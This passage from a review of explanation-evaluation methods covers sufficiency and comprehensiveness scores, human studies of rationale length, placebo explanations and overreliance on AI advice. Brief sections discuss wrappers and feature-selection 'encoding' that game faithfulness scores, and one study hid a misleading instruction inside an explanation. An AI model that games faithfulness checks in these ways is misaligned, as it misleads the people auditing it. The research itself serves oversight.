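Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead used models that had no real signal to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as punctuation marks in random order, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and a more recent version, ModernBERT, on 8,000 sequences at a time, and both models classified new sequences at about chance level. No position or token should have mattered, so an unbiased attribution method would have spread its top choices evenly.

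The methods didn't spread their choices evenly across positions. The simple gradient method was the most biased toward particular positions in most of the comparisons. On sequences of periods and commas, its choices for ModernBERT were 0.66 away from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for LIME.

Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness revealed the position bias. On the sequences of distinct punctuation marks, the simple gradient method had the strongest bias of the six methods for BERT (0.44), but it scored 0.00 on both tests. All the other scores, for both models, were within 0.07 of 0.

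Kamp and colleagues conclude that the scores can't detect such biases in models that have failed to learn their task. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because if no word affects the output, no ranking of the words is more faithful than another. Two scores near 0 correctly show that the model barely responds to its input, as with the heavily pruned Mistral model.

Similar biases can appear in models that perform their task well. The researchers also trained both models to recognize statements about causes, with an F1 score above 0.98. Each positive text contained three causal sentences, and the dataset included all six possible orders. If position didn't matter, the first, second and third sentences would have received the highest attribution score equally often. With BERT, the last sentence received it slightly more often.

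### Comparing explanations of one fixed model

Few developers would go to the trouble of building a wrapper, so the scores may still be useful for their ordinary purpose, which is to compare several explanations of one model that nobody has tampered with. Chan and colleagues' results support this, as does Edin and colleagues' finding that normalizing the scores hardly changes the ranking of attribution methods within a model.

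The reply works against the wrapper but not against encoding, which REAL-X produced even though no one intended to deceive. Fixing the model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a fixed model outputs the probabilities in the chest pain example, and the evaluator fills in missing results by averaging over their possible values. For a patient whose troponin and heart scan are both abnormal, the model outputs 0.9.

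| Rationale | s(only R kept) | SUFF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Heart scan | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Troponin and heart scan | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Sufficiency correctly favors the complete explanation when two features are allowed, but it favors the heart scan alone when only one is. Under the one-feature limit, a method that marks the relevant image for every patient will always omit the troponin. Comprehensiveness doesn't expose the omission, because removing the scan alone lowers the output to 0.5, which is also the model's average output with no information. Very short explanations therefore create a risk of encoding even when nobody intends to deceive.

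Gaming is also hard to distinguish from ordinary optimization. Researchers optimize the score when they try twenty methods and publish the one that scores best, or when they use a search like Hase and colleagues' to find the best subset of features. Hsia and colleagues argue that such efforts shouldn't count as gaming, because benchmarks exist to encourage them. In their view, higher scores on a good benchmark require real improvements, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't meet that standard.

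That seems right for leaderboards and for companies' claims about their own products. It is too harsh for a developer who wants to know whether LIME or Integrated Gradients describes a particular classifier better. The scores are reasonable evidence if the model was fixed beforehand, neither method was tuned on the scores, and the difference between the methods is large compared with their lead over random explanations. Even then, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a metric can be reliable without measuring the right requirement.

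### A sequence of checks

1. **Fix the model first.** Confirm that the model under test is the one that users get, and that it was final before anyone chose the explanations.
2. **Score random rationales of the same length on the same model.** If they do almost as well as the real ones, the scores can't support a choice between methods.
3. **Look at both scores together.** If both are near 0, check whether the model has learned anything before judging its explanations.
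4. **Repeat the test with a different removal operation**, preferably one that produces realistic inputs. A large change in the scores may mean that the model is reacting to the alteration itself.
5. **Change something outside the rationale and generate the explanation again.** If the marks move, as they did from "hollow" to "resplendent", the explanation depends on something it didn't show.
6. **Test for encoding if the method learned to select features.** Use an evaluator that learned from randomly masked inputs, and check whether the choice of features predicts the label beyond their values.
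7. **Run the attribution method on a model trained with random labels.** If it keeps marking the first word, be suspicious when it marks the first word in real inputs too.

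## Testing what people can infer from the selected parts alone

A rationale with a good sufficiency score is enough for the model, but a person who reads only those words may have no idea what the model predicted. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example from a model that answered questions about a paragraph. Given "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly selected "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. The researchers then kept deleting the least important word of the question for as long as the answer stayed the same. Only "did" remained, and the model's confidence rose to 0.91. As a rationale for the question, "did" has a sufficiency score of −0.13, which is better than the whole question's score of 0.

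The same procedure shortened inputs for three tasks to an average of about two words. For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the models had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another. They also had workers choose between each shortened version and a version of the same length made by deleting random words.

| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, shortened | Chose the model's version over the random one |
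|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph (F1) | 80.6% | 31.7% | 53.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another: yes | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| The same: neither follows nor contradicts | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| The same: contradicts | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| Questions about a photograph | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

People had little or no preference for the words the model needed over random ones, except with the photographs. Their accuracy on the "neither" examples hardly fell, probably because "neither" is a natural answer when there is almost nothing to read. A test that used only those examples would make the shortened versions look fine.

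Images can have the same problem. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used the search for sufficient input subsets to choose 5% of the pixels in each small photograph, then blanked out the rest. The classifiers still assigned 92% to 95% of the photographs to the correct class out of ten. People classified only 19.2% correctly, compared with about 94% for whole images and 10% by guessing. The study tested only four people and didn't show them random pixels for comparison, but the gap between them and the classifiers is very large.

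Carter and colleagues blame the model for this, not the explanation. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels for one classifier were mostly on the plate and the table. If a classifier can recognize pizza from a table, a faithful rationale should show the table, even if it looks odd. People can therefore fail the test because the model relies on patterns that mean nothing to them, or because the rationale leaves out context that they need but the model doesn't.

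### Designing the test

In the basic test, people predict the model's label from the rationale alone. The experimenter hides the rest of the input, because people who can see all of it may not rely on the rationale. Ideally, the experimenter also hides how much text is missing.

A participant's answer counts as correct if it matches the model's label, even when that label is wrong. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for a bird classifier, participants succeeded if they chose the same species as the model, whether or not the model had identified the bird correctly. The test therefore needs some examples where the model erred. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test with 20 texts from each of two datasets, chosen so that the models were right on 80% to 90% of them.

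Participants should also rate their confidence, which helps to separate understanding from lucky guesses. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) combined each person's choice and confidence into one score. An explanation scored 1 if the person confidently chose the model's class and 0.5 if they chose it without confidence. Wrong choices scored -1 and -0.5 respectively, and "no preference" scored 0. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, mean confidence on a four-point scale was 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones, so participants had some sense of when they were right.

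It is useful to let people answer "cannot tell". *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) included this option when testing whether people could recognize degraded images, because people forced to choose among ten classes would be right a tenth of the time by luck.

An experiment that varies the length of the rationale also needs a control for length, because more words usually help people guess, whichever words they are. Suppose people predict the label correctly 70% of the time from 20 words that the model selected, and 68% of the time from 20 random words of the same text. The model's selection then adds only two percentage points to the accuracy people reach with random words. The random text should also have about as many separate phrases as the rationale, since scattered words are harder to read.

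Each person should see each input only once, because someone who sees 10% of a review and later a different 20% can combine the two.

### Film reviews at five lengths

Shen and colleagues followed most of this design in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They first built a model called LimitedInk to produce rationales of controlled length. It works like the selector and predictor of Lei and colleagues, except that the user sets the number of words, *k*, in advance.

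During training, the selector draws a word *k* times, with higher chances for words it scores as more important, and keeps every word drawn at least once. Because it can draw the same word more than once, it may keep fewer than *k* words, so the training objective includes a penalty for missing the target length. The penalty sorts the selection values of all *n* words from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of *n* − *k* zeros followed by *k* ones. For example, if *k* is 2 and a five-word text has the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the sorted values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 are compared with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the differences add up to 0.8. The penalty reaches 0 only when exactly two words have the value 1 and the rest have 0. A second penalty encourages the selector to choose unbroken phrases.

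On the Movie Reviews dataset, the best version of LimitedInk predicted from half of each review and had an F1 score of 0.90. A model given the full reviews scored 0.91, and three earlier models that select rationales scored 0.79 to 0.84.

For the human study, Shen and colleagues sampled 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly. They extracted rationales containing 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of each review, and made random selections with the same number of words and a similar number of phrases. Ellipses of random length replaced the hidden text. Participants guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

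The researchers recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into ten groups. Each review had ten versions, and each group saw a different one, so nobody saw the same review twice. In the end, 110 workers took part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 planned assignments. Each assignment had five reviews, one at each length, so each of the ten versions received about 585 judgments.

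When shown 10% of the text, people were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time with random text. The model's selections helped only when they were longer. The table gives F1 scores for people's guesses.

| Share of review shown | Negative reviews, LimitedInk | Negative reviews, random | Positive reviews, LimitedInk | Positive reviews, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
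| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

LimitedInk's score, averaged over the two kinds of review, rose by 0.065 between 20% and 30% of the text, by 0.035 between 30% and 40%, and by only 0.01 after that. Shen and colleagues suggest that people have most of the information they need at around 40%. Most earlier studies on this dataset extracted 10% to 30%.

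The safer conclusion from the 10% result is that the model's choice of words didn't help at that length. The result doesn't show that the rationales were worse than random text, because a difference of two percentage points could easily arise by chance with 585 judgments on each side. The paper reports a significant difference (p = 0.02), but that test compares the average label people gave, not how often they were right.

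### Why a sufficient rationale can mislead a reader

Lost context probably explains the failure. Shen and colleagues give the example of "life-affirming", which a model can select without the "not" in front of it. A reader who sees only "life-affirming" will reasonably guess that the reviewer liked the film.

Short fragments also make it hard to distinguish a reviewer's opinion from a description of the plot. The instructions for participants included the fragments "it's obvious he a loser" and "finding a love interest", both from a positive review. The first sounds negative and the second positive, but both describe a character rather than what the reviewer thought.

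The predictor has an advantage because it trained on many such fragments with their labels, while the participants saw only a few worked examples. Shen and colleagues designed LimitedInk to take context into account and to prefer whole phrases, yet its shortest rationales still didn't help. The researchers didn't measure how often lost context caused a wrong guess, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

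The study was also limited to one dataset and one extraction method, and it included no reviews that the model had misclassified. Participants who correctly guessed the reviewer's opinion therefore also guessed the model's label, so the results can't show whether a rationale would have revealed a mistake. LimitedInk also trained a separate model for each length, so the 10% and 50% rationales differ in more than length.

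The percentages don't transfer easily to other texts either. Reviews in this dataset average 774 tokens, so 10% is about 77 tokens and 40% is about 310. For the abusive comment, one word out of ten is enough for both the model and a human reader, because "moron" needs little context. The finding supports testing short rationales on people, but it doesn't justify adopting 40% as a rule.

### Showing a sequence of sufficient explanations

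If people can infer too little from the smallest sufficient subset, one could also show them larger ones. *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations* (Luss and Dhurandhar, 2021) proposes a sequence of explanations that starts with the whole input and shrinks at each step. Every explanation keeps the original prediction, and no part of the input can return once it has been removed.

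Let δᵢ be the part of the input that remains at step *i*. The method finds it by minimizing

c × f(δ) + βᵢ × (size of δ) + η × (squared distance between δ and δᵢ₋₁),

where no feature of δ may exceed its value in δᵢ₋₁. The function *f* penalizes any δ that the model would put in another class. The second term favors smaller explanations, and the researchers increase βᵢ along the sequence. The third term discourages large jumps.

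A path-sufficient sequence can give a different result from deleting words one at a time. In one example, a classifier wrongly assigned a post about a relaxation device called the Zygon to a newsgroup about cars. Feng and colleagues' deletion procedure removed every word, because the classifier assigned even an empty document to that newsgroup. The path-sufficient sequence ended with seven words, including "bought", "new" and "use", which suggest that the classifier associated talk of buying things with cars.

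Running an older method repeatedly with different size limits doesn't produce such a sequence. Luss and Dhurandhar tried this on photographs of faces with the contrastive explanations method, which looks for one small sufficient subset. Only 48% of the features in the smallest explanation had also been in the previous one, so a reader would see regions disappear and new ones take their place.

But the steps aren't always small. For one credit applicant in good standing, the age of the oldest account went from 207 months to 192, 175, 171 and 166, and then to 11. The applicant learns that an account somewhat younger than 166 months might also have been enough, but the sequence includes no value between 166 months and a much less realistic 11.

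Luss and Dhurandhar tested the method on 37 people with quantitative backgrounds. Participants saw a handwritten digit and one explanation from each of two models, one 99.9% accurate and the other 60.2% accurate. They were told both predictions, such as 6 and 5, and had to decide which model had predicted the 6 or answer "cannot tell". Each person answered 30 questions, covering ten digits with three kinds of explanation.

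| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants who found it most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Path-sufficient sequence | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| LIME | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| One small sufficient subset | 41.1% | 35.1% |

Both differences in accuracy between the sequence and the other explanations were statistically significant. But LIME's score was low partly because people often chose "cannot tell" for it. Participants who found the sequence most useful answered 68% of its questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who preferred LIME.

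This study provides weaker evidence about short rationales than the film review study does, because participants could see the whole digit. They had to match an explanation to a prediction, which is easier than working out the prediction from the rationale. One model was also much better than the other, so if the digit looked like a 6, people could look for signs of the better model and assume it had predicted the 6. The sequence gave them several images to compare, while the other methods gave them one. Without a random sequence as a control, we can't tell whether people benefited from the order of the images or just from seeing more of them.

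Luss and Dhurandhar (2024), who developed the method, still held that minimal explanations are often too sparse. *When Stability Meets Sufficiency* presents the sequence as a way to give people more information without overwhelming them.

### The cost of longer explanations

Longer explanations take more effort to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using rules they wrote by hand. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. For example, a rule might be that an alien wants spices when it is calm and the weather is sunny. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analyzed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing a set of practice questions.

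Participants predicted a recommendation for an alien, checked a given one, or decided whether it would still be right after one fact about the alien changed. The researchers varied how many lines each explanation had (2, 5 or 10), how long each line was, how many new concepts were defined, and how often terms recurred. They recorded response time, accuracy and how hard people found each explanation to use.

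Each extra line added 1.0 second to the response time for recipes and 1.2 seconds for medicines. Each new concept added about six seconds. Repeating terms made no significant difference. The effect of extra lines was significant only for medicines according to the reported p-values, but only for recipes according to the paper's text. People also rated explanations with more lines or more concepts as harder to use.

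None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people took longer instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies, time limits had lowered accuracy considerably. A moderator with hundreds of comments to review may face time pressure more like that in the pilot studies than in the main experiments.

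These results differ from those of the film review study, where longer rationales helped, because every set of rules contained all the information needed for the answer. Extra lines only gave people more to read, whereas the longer film rationales contained evidence that the shorter ones lacked. Added length therefore helps when it provides information the reader needs, and otherwise only increases reading time.

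In the experiments on length, people also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide what would happen after a change than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. This is a problem for anyone, such as a declined loan applicant, who wants to use an explanation to work out what would change a decision.

### Evidence since 2025

Developers still look for the smallest sufficient subset, as Bassan and colleagues did in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*. Yet no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the film review experiment, with people predicting a model's label from rationales of several lengths and from random text of equal length. We don't know whether the 40% figure would hold for newer models or other kinds of text.

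The closest recent work with people concerns explanations that language models write in sentences. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted how a model would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Explanations could help when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up. They often failed when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, and persuasive explanations could distract people. When the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question, many people predicted the answer correctly without an explanation, so experimenters should avoid cases that are too easy for an explanation to matter.

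A 2026 study summarized by OpenTrain used language models as the readers. It limited the length of explanations for science questions in English and Persian, then checked whether several models could still answer correctly. Shorter explanations were often still sufficient, but accuracy fell when they were shortened too much.

Replacing human readers with a model is much cheaper, and researchers also do it when they evaluate other kinds of explanation. *ConSim* (2025) has a language model study examples of a classifier's predictions and then predict its output on new inputs. Sun trains a second model to predict the outputs of the model being explained, and measures how much more accurate its predictions become when it gets the explanations. Sun justifies this by citing earlier work in which such scores correlated with people's judgments of how useful the explanations were.

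That correlation may not hold for very short rationales. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on photographs with only the selected 5% of pixels visible, and these networks classified 92% to 95% of similar photographs correctly. Those pixels would have scored as excellent explanations in a test that used a model instead of people, although people could identify fewer than one photograph in five.

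## Testing how reduced explanations change decisions

Moderators, doctors and loan officers can usually see the whole input, and an explanation only draws their attention to parts of it. A short explanation can't take away context, then, as it did with Shen and colleagues' film review fragments. But it can change which parts people read carefully, how often they follow the model's advice and how long they take. It can also leave them feeling better informed than they are. Experiments need to measure these outcomes separately, because an explanation can improve one and make another worse.

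### Marking one insult or all of them

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) directly tested whether sufficient information is enough for people judging Wikipedia comments. Participants saw the comments with highlights from the 2018 model of Carton and colleagues, which is designed to mark every attack.

The full highlights showed everything the model had marked. If the model had marked several separate passages, the partial highlights showed only the one from which it could predict best. The keyword highlights came from a separate, much simpler classifier and marked words such as "morons" regardless of context.

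Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so to give the task a definite answer, participants guessed what percentage of other people would call the comment toxic: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or over 75%. The correct answers came from another 108 people who had rated the comments beforehand, 54 for each comment. The main experiment had 480 participants, 80 in each of six conditions. Each judged 48 comments and earned five cents for every correct answer on top of a fixed payment.

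The model predicted the right range for 86% of ordinary comments, but the researchers picked 12 comments from each range so that it would be right on only half of them. Measured against the new ratings, its accuracy was 37.5%. People without any help scored 54.4%.

This choice makes it harder for an explanation to pass the test just by persuading people to defer to the model. If a model is more accurate than its users, deferring to it will raise their accuracy even if they learn nothing from the explanation. Here, an explanation could help only if it led people to overrule the model's mistakes more often than its correct answers. The instructions also warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable".

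| Prediction shown | Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| No | Full | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Yes | None | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Yes | Full | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Yes | Partial | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
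| Yes | Keyword | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

In every row, accuracy, false negatives and false positives add up to 1, apart from rounding. False negatives here are therefore answers that put the comment in too low a range, and false positives put it in too high a range.

When people could see the model's prediction, none of the three kinds of highlight significantly changed their accuracy. Accuracy with partial and full highlights differed by only 0.002. With partial highlights, people rated about one more comment in 48 too low and about one fewer too high, and they took 0.7 seconds longer per comment. None of these differences was significant.

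People did about as well with the keyword highlights as with the others, even though the keyword highlights came from a different classifier and didn't necessarily match the prediction on the screen. So this experiment gives no evidence that people benefited from the faithfulness of the other highlights.

### Why a tie doesn't prove equivalence

Carton and colleagues chose a sample size that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of 5 percentage points. If the answers varied as much as in their pilot study, the margin of error for comparing two conditions is about 3.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with partial highlights lowering accuracy by 3 points or raising it by nearly 4.

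A more serious problem is that partial and full highlights were identical for many comments. They differed only when the model had marked several separate passages, and Carton and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They do report that the model predicted "nontoxic" for roughly half the comments, and that these had little or no highlighting in any version.

We can roughly estimate how many comments in the other half looked different in the two conditions. In the 2018 sample, 29% of the comments with any attack had more than one. If the same share of the 24 or so comments with highlights had several marked passages, only about seven of the 48 would have looked different. A difference of 0.05 over all 48 would then require a difference of 34 percentage points on those seven. The true number could be higher, because this sample was more toxic and the model can also mark harmless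 passages. But even if all 24 had several marked passages, the difference on them would have to be 10 points.

The partial highlights also weren't always sufficient. The researchers kept only the best single passage, but the model may sometimes have needed two passages together.

The question put to participants may not have depended much on the highlights, either. Carton and colleagues suggest that participants had trouble predicting how other people would react to an insult, not finding it. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a 2025 paper that reanalyzes two earlier experiments with text, supports this distinction. It reports that explanations reliably improved people's decisions when they had to detect deceptive texts. When they had to classify the sentiment of a text, most of the explanations could add almost nothing to what they already knew. Finding an insult is probably more like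 judging sentiment than detecting a lie.

A better test would use only comments with at least two marked passages, each enough for the prediction by itself. With 48 such comments and 80 people per condition, the test would be about as likely to detect a 5-point difference on them as Carton and colleagues' study was to detect one over its whole sample. The researchers recommend sampling for cases in which the highlights differ. Participants should also have to say which passages the writer must remove, because a moderator can correctly reject a comment after noticing only one of its insults.

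Such a test should also keep the form of the explanation constant. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares an interactive SHAP bar chart of every feature's contribution with an if-then rule from Anchors. This is close to comparing a full explanation with a reduced one, but the two also differ in form. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists a related limitation of its own experiment, which didn't control how much information each explanation contained. The combined explanations probably overloaded people with information.

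### Placebo explanations

Another useful control is an explanation that contains no information. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) included this control in an experiment with 796 people that also varied how many features they saw.

The participants compared two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was more accurate. Participants saw an explanation of each model and had to choose the one that would do better in the real world. Every explanation was a bar chart in the same format, but the source of the numbers varied between participants. The numbers came from SHAP, from one of two kinds of linear model (ridge or lasso regression), or, as a placebo,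 from a random number generator.

Each participant answered ten questions, which showed the top 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 features. Half the experimental conditions used a dense dataset with 19 numerical features, and the other half used a sparse version with eight more features, most of them categorical. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
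|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

On the sparse data, SHAP's 69.5% was about nine points better than the random-bar placebo. Without the placebo, it would have looked like an improvement of almost 20 points over guessing. The ridge explanations did worse than random bars on the same data. Dinu and colleagues think that people shown random bars may have picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions told them not to. That strategy would have been right in five of ten cases on the dense data and six of ten on the sparse data, which fits the results well.

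Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. In an earlier study, people predicted a model's output better when the model used fewer features, but this may not hold for every task. Dinu and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to show that one feature is as good as 19. The estimated effect on the log-odds of a correct choice was 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). If this is the effect of each additional feature, going from 1 to 19 could nearly triple the odds of a correct choice or cut them by about 40%.

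The task also differed from a moderator's. Someone judging which of two models is better may need a different explanation from someone deciding about one comment.

### Highlights and errors of omission

In the experiment with Wikipedia comments, highlights had their clearest effect when people didn't see the model's prediction. Adding full highlights raised the false negative rate from 0.276 to 0.353 (p = 0.004) and lowered the false positive rate from 0.179 to 0.133 (p = 0.034). On average, each person rated almost four more of the 48 comments too low and about two fewer too high. Accuracy fell by three percentage points, but the change wasn't significant.

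Carton and colleagues think people focused on the highlighted text and overlooked the rest, which sometimes contained abuse that the model had missed. Seeing no highlights may also have reassured people. When predictions were visible, explanations made people less likely to agree with the model that a comment was toxic, and more likely to agree that a comment with nothing highlighted was not toxic.

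That trust was often misplaced, because the model rated 39.6% of the comments too low. Even a full explanation covers only the evidence the model used. If a sarcastic insult didn't affect the model's rating, a perfectly faithful explanation won't mark it.

Partial highlights might make this worse, because they leave even more of the abuse unmarked. The false negative rate was slightly higher with partial highlights than with full ones (0.357 against 0.337), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Perhaps only a few comments differed between the two conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

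If missing abuse is worse for a platform than checking a harmless comment twice, the shift in errors caused by highlights could make moderation worse even though accuracy is unchanged. Moderators might do better if they read the comment before seeing the highlights, but they would lose some of the time that highlights can save.

### Following wrong advice

Showing the model's prediction raised people's agreement with it from 0.432 to 0.535. People became more accurate when the prediction was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights didn't help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Agreement was 0.533 with full highlights and 0.519 with partial highlights, compared with 0.535 with the prediction alone.

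In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured reliance more directly by recording each person's decision before and after the AI's advice. Participants looked at the grades, family background and finances of Portuguese university students and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of 15 cases, and could change their answer.

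The analysis covered 283 people. Some got no explanation, while others saw each feature's contribution as colored highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text. The content was the same in all three formats.

People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's advice, which made them about as accurate as the AI alone. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could only partly distinguish good advice from bad.

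The format affected how persuasive the advice was. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with bar charts and 6.5 times as high with text, although both estimates were very imprecise. Highlights had no significant effect. For people without experience of AI, text explanations made the AI more convincing but barely helped them judge whether to believe it. Those who read text explanations switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and in 73.3% of the cases where it was wrong.

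Spillner and colleagues explored data they had collected for another purpose, so these subgroup figures need confirmation. But they suggest a risk in comparing reduced and full explanations. Full explanations are usually longer, and the extra length might persuade people even if they learn nothing from the additional evidence. To rule this out, an experiment has to include enough wrong advice and report results for right and wrong advice separately.

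Two other studies also found that explanations can increase reliance without necessarily improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people's accuracy didn't differ significantly between explanation conditions (p = 0.44), but they followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that written explanations led to severe overreliance among clinical experts, but could help when shown with a saliency map, which marks regions of the medical image. Both studies tested explanations written in sentences, which can sound convincing in ways that a few highlighted words can't.

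### How closely people look

A complete explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't read it. In 44.8% of cases, participants in Spillner and colleagues' study gave their final answer less than five seconds after seeing the AI's advice.

The researchers also tested participants by hiding an instruction in one of the explanations. The instruction was to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

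People may still have been taking the task seriously. The hidden test was in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so there was little reason to read the explanation. People generally spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Quick answers were also no less accurate. People were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20.

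People took longer with more elaborate formats, spending 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. For Wikipedia comments, however, highlights saved time. Seeing a prediction without highlights slowed people down from 10.16 to 11.87 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Full highlights brought the time back to 9.95 seconds (p = 0.032 against the prediction alone). Partial highlights didn't save any more time than full ones, which is unsurprising, since marking fewer words doesn't shorten the comment.

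A short explanation should help more when people have to calculate with it. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) studied this by asking participants to predict whether an alien was healthy from several measurements and an attribution score for each. To use all the information, participants had to multiply each measurement by its score and add up the results.

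Suppose every measurement is 1, the scores are 0.9, −0.7, −0.3 and −0.2, and a negative total means the alien is sick. The total is −0.3, so the alien is sick. Someone in a hurry who uses only the two scores largest in magnitude gets 0.2 and concludes that the alien is healthy. The full explanation is accurate, but it misleads a person who can't process all of it. A sparse explanation, which has only a few nonzero scores, can avoid this if those scores are chosen to reproduce the model's output by themselves, rather than made by cutting off the end of the full list.

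Nofshin and colleagues first ran the task on small decision trees that simulated users. The trees with an unlimited cognitive budget could use every score and did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations, while those limited to the two largest scores did better with sparse ones.

The researchers then put real participants under time pressure to limit their cognitive budget in a similar way. They report in the text that sparse explanations were better than faithful ones under time pressure (p < 0.01), but their table of results for all participants shows no significant difference. The positive result may apply only to the better-performing half of each group, which the researchers also analyzed separately. The groups had a median of ten people before that split. Shorter explanations plausibly help hurried people, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do.

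### Looking for a forbidden feature

The same study has stronger evidence about a task where omitting information from an explanation is dangerous. Nofshin and colleagues asked participants to decide whether a doctor had used one forbidden trait, an alien's "glow", in a diagnosis. The task simulates a compliance officer checking whether a lending model used an applicant's gender.

Participants first studied ten cases with the correct answers and then judged 30 on their own. They saw one of four types of explanation. The faithful type reproduced the model's behavior near the input as closely as possible. The other three were sparse, robust (changing little between similar inputs), or both, and each was as faithful as its restriction allowed.

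The model often depended on the forbidden trait only slightly. A faithful explanation might give glow a score of 0.05, while a sparse one would give it 0 and give nonzero scores only to a few more influential traits. People with faithful explanations did better than each of the other three groups (p < 0.01 for each comparison).

The sparse explanations often left out the fact that participants needed, so the result is unsurprising, but it illustrates that a reduced explanation can be adequate for one task and useless for another. One participant with sparse explanations noticed that something was wrong: "it seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples". That person could notice because the practice cases came with the correct answers. A real compliance officer usually has no such answers and might accept the zero as correct. A credit denial notice that lists only a few factors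 carries a similar risk.

The groups were so small that the size of the advantage is uncertain. Nofshin and colleagues also analyzed only the 156 of 287 recruits who passed questions about how to read the explanations, so their results may overstate how well ordinary users would do.

### What people infer from omissions

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. The models were simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was accurate, so any mistake came from the reader.

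Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or "cannot infer". One statement was about something the explanation showed and the other was about something it didn't show, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

For example, one explanation was a chart of how the prediction would change if two measurements varied and the others stayed fixed. The researchers had picked those two at random from the measurements the model used, so the chart didn't show whether they were the two most influential. Many people concluded that they were.

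| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of two measurements | 85% | Below 39% |
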